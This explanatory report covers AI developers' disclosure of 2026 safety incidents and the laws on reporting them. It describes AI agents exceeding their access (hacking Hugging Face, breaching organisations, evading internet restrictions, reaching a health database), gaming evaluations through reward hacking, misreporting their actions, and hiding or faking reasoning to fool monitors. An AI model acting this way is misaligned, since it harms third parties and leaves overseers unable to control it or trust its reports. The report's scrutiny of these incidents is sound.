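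NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways. It was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. The improvement and the failure may be related. For example, if an airline's website is down, a persistent assistant might not give up on booking a flight but log in to the customer's email, without being asked, to look for another way. Jain spoke of a trade-off involving safety, but did not say in the published remarks that persistence caused the failure.

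OpenAI disclosed much less about the tests than about the decision. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal report did not identify them. The usual reason for secrecy, that details could help criminals, is weak here. If OpenAI had disclosed that the model misreported its actions in, say, 4% of tests, compared with 1% for its predecessor, criminals would have gained nothing useful, but independent researchers would have learned how far short the model fell and whether a rival's model with similar results ought to be on sale.

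The Wall Street Journal called OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving AI agents could slow the industry down. It came 16 days after Sam Altman agreed that developers should pace themselves, and a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where a new model would have been welcome. Cancelling a launch, like pausing training, is evidence of sincerity because the developer gives something up. But OpenAI could already offer customers GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, so it may have given up less than the headlines suggested.

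Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This leaves open how high the bar is for models used only inside the company, and several of the year's worst incidents involved such models.

### How quickly companies reported incidents

In July 2026 Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack by AI agents before their developer had realised that the agents were its own. The table gives the dates of that attack and two other incidents. Its sources are OpenAI's technical report on the attack, Anadolu Agency for the Anthropic case, and the Press Trust of India for the September incident.

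| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | First disclosure | Developer's own disclosure | Time from event to developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July | 8 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic | 30 July | 91 to 120 days, if the first breach was in April |
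| OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

Seven days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. It disclosed this one day later. Greater willingness to disclose could have shortened the delay by at most that one day. To shorten it further, OpenAI would have needed to notice sooner what its agents were doing.

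OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood published fuller reports on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI had said that its models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. A company that reports an incident within a day will often get details like these wrong, which is a reason to publish a fuller account later. Delaying the first report to avoid such errors is hard to justify, because other possible victims need to check their systems straight away.

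Anthropic's delay was the longest of the three. It made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's, and the timing has at least two plausible explanations. OpenAI's news may have prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, in which case it reported its findings fairly promptly. Or Anthropic may have known for some time and waited until a rival had drawn most of the criticism. The date Anthropic first knew would largely settle the question, so an incident report is more useful if it includes that date as well as the date of the incident.

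ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face news set off a wave of similar admissions. One concerned an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system database. The article doesn't give the date of the access or of its discovery, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly.

The political response in the United States has mostly been about the incidents themselves. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. California later sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the hack was just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The number is hard to judge without a description of the other 79, since a model that opens a file it shouldn't and one that breaks into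 another company could each count as one incident. If even ten of them were comparable to the Hugging Face hack, the public had heard of only a small part of the problem.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to control in internal tests, though none was yet superintelligent. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

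The sources gave two technical reasons. The first involves reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward without doing what the test was meant to encourage, which can include getting around safety rules. The second involves the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers have relied on to catch bad intentions early. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy whoever was checking.

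If this is right, it also weakens disclosure. Much of what a company can tell the public about its model comes from tests and the model's written reasoning. If those are misleading, even an honest report would mislead the public.

The report has limits as evidence. Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell which of them had worked with the models and which had only heard about them secondhand. But neither company denied in its published reply that such models exist, and both have shown what unreleased models can do. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an OpenAI model that helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians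 can check a proof without access to the model, so a company can demonstrate a capability convincingly without releasing the model.

One option under discussion is for companies to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

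The Hugging Face hack supports the first of these claims, because unreleased models carried it out from a test environment. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still escape, be stolen or influence the design of its successor. OpenAI seems to accept this in principle, since its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios only that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, which doesn't address what happens to the models it never releases.

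People who hear that a company has decided not to release a model may therefore be reassured too easily. Suppose a company announces that it has withheld a model for safety reasons, but 2,000 engineers still give the model work every day. A reader who assumes the model is unused will worry less than one who knows about this work and understands that most of the risk to outsiders from an escape remains.

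Politicians responded within hours. According to IBTimes UK, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. Both are Democrats, as were several others quoted, which fits the growing partisan gap in opinion about AI. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time that morning, in premarket trading. This is weak evidence of how investors responded, because Casar's comment refers to important news from Nvidia the day before.

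Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, and that developers would face enormous civil and criminal liability for any damage. But he regards the fears as a distraction and doesn't think they call for regulation. Liability encourages companies to be careful, but it can also discourage them from disclosing dangers, because an admission could later be used as evidence against them.

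### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require developers to disclose some information about their most powerful models, but much of it goes only to government authorities.

| Law | What the public receives | What only an authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company's safety framework, and a report on risks and tests for each new model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, and summaries of the risks from internal use |
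| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | A summary of the content used to train the model | Notice that a model counts as posing a systemic risk, technical documentation, and serious incidents |

According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the reporting rules for large developers in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, so its rules can cover models that California's do not.

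California requires a company to publish a report on a new model before releasing it to the public, but not if the company uses the model only internally. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about two months in the spring. If it had never announced the model, that use would not have required it to tell the public anything about it. A shelved model like GPT-6.1 Astra may never require a public report either, even though the reasons for shelving it are among the most useful facts a developer could share. The state's Office of Emergency Services should receive summaries of any assessment a company makes of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential.

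California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hack of Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company's duty to report a similar attack could depend on how its lawyers interpreted the second rule. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, but without identifying the companies, so the public would still depend on the company, the victim or a journalist to learn which developer had lost control of a model.

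A safety bill that Anthropic proposed also has a high threshold, applying only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Tom's Hardware, which points this out, finds it ironic because the company has warned investors of existential risks to humanity. A high threshold spares regulators hundreds of trivial reports, but they may not hear of near misses that would have warned them.

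In California and New York the period for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers or identifies it. Suppose a model breaks into another firm's computers on 1 March, and its developer doesn't read the relevant records until 1 June. If the developer then reports within California's 15 days, the authority hears of the attack on 16 June:

92 days until discovery + 15 days to report = 107 days

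The developer has met the deadline, although a competitor that checked its records daily would have had to report by 17 March. Lawmakers could remove the advantage of checking less often by also requiring developers to review their agents' actions at fixed intervals.

United States law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the main risks to their business in a public prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among them. The warning is weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than it appears. Lawyers include remote dangers in these lists because investors can sue over a risk the company left out, but rarely over one it mentioned.

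Some of the most informative disclosures remain voluntary. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has promised public reports, and says the work supports its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence that six technology companies signed in September. The arrangement covers parts of the company that California's public reports do not, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, so OpenAI could end it.

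OpenAI has also published figures on how its models' perplexity has changed, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / p

Perplexity is 1/p, where p is the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. A model that typically gave the right word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest available thing to an IQ score for models, and proposes that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new threshold of capability.

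Publishing a model's perplexity gives little help to attackers, who can't build a model from it. The public could learn from these scores that a company's internal models had moved far ahead of the ones on sale, provided the company included the internal models and tested them all on the same text. Perplexity doesn't show whether a model will stay within its instructions, and OpenAI says that measures of intelligence don't guarantee that people can control a system.
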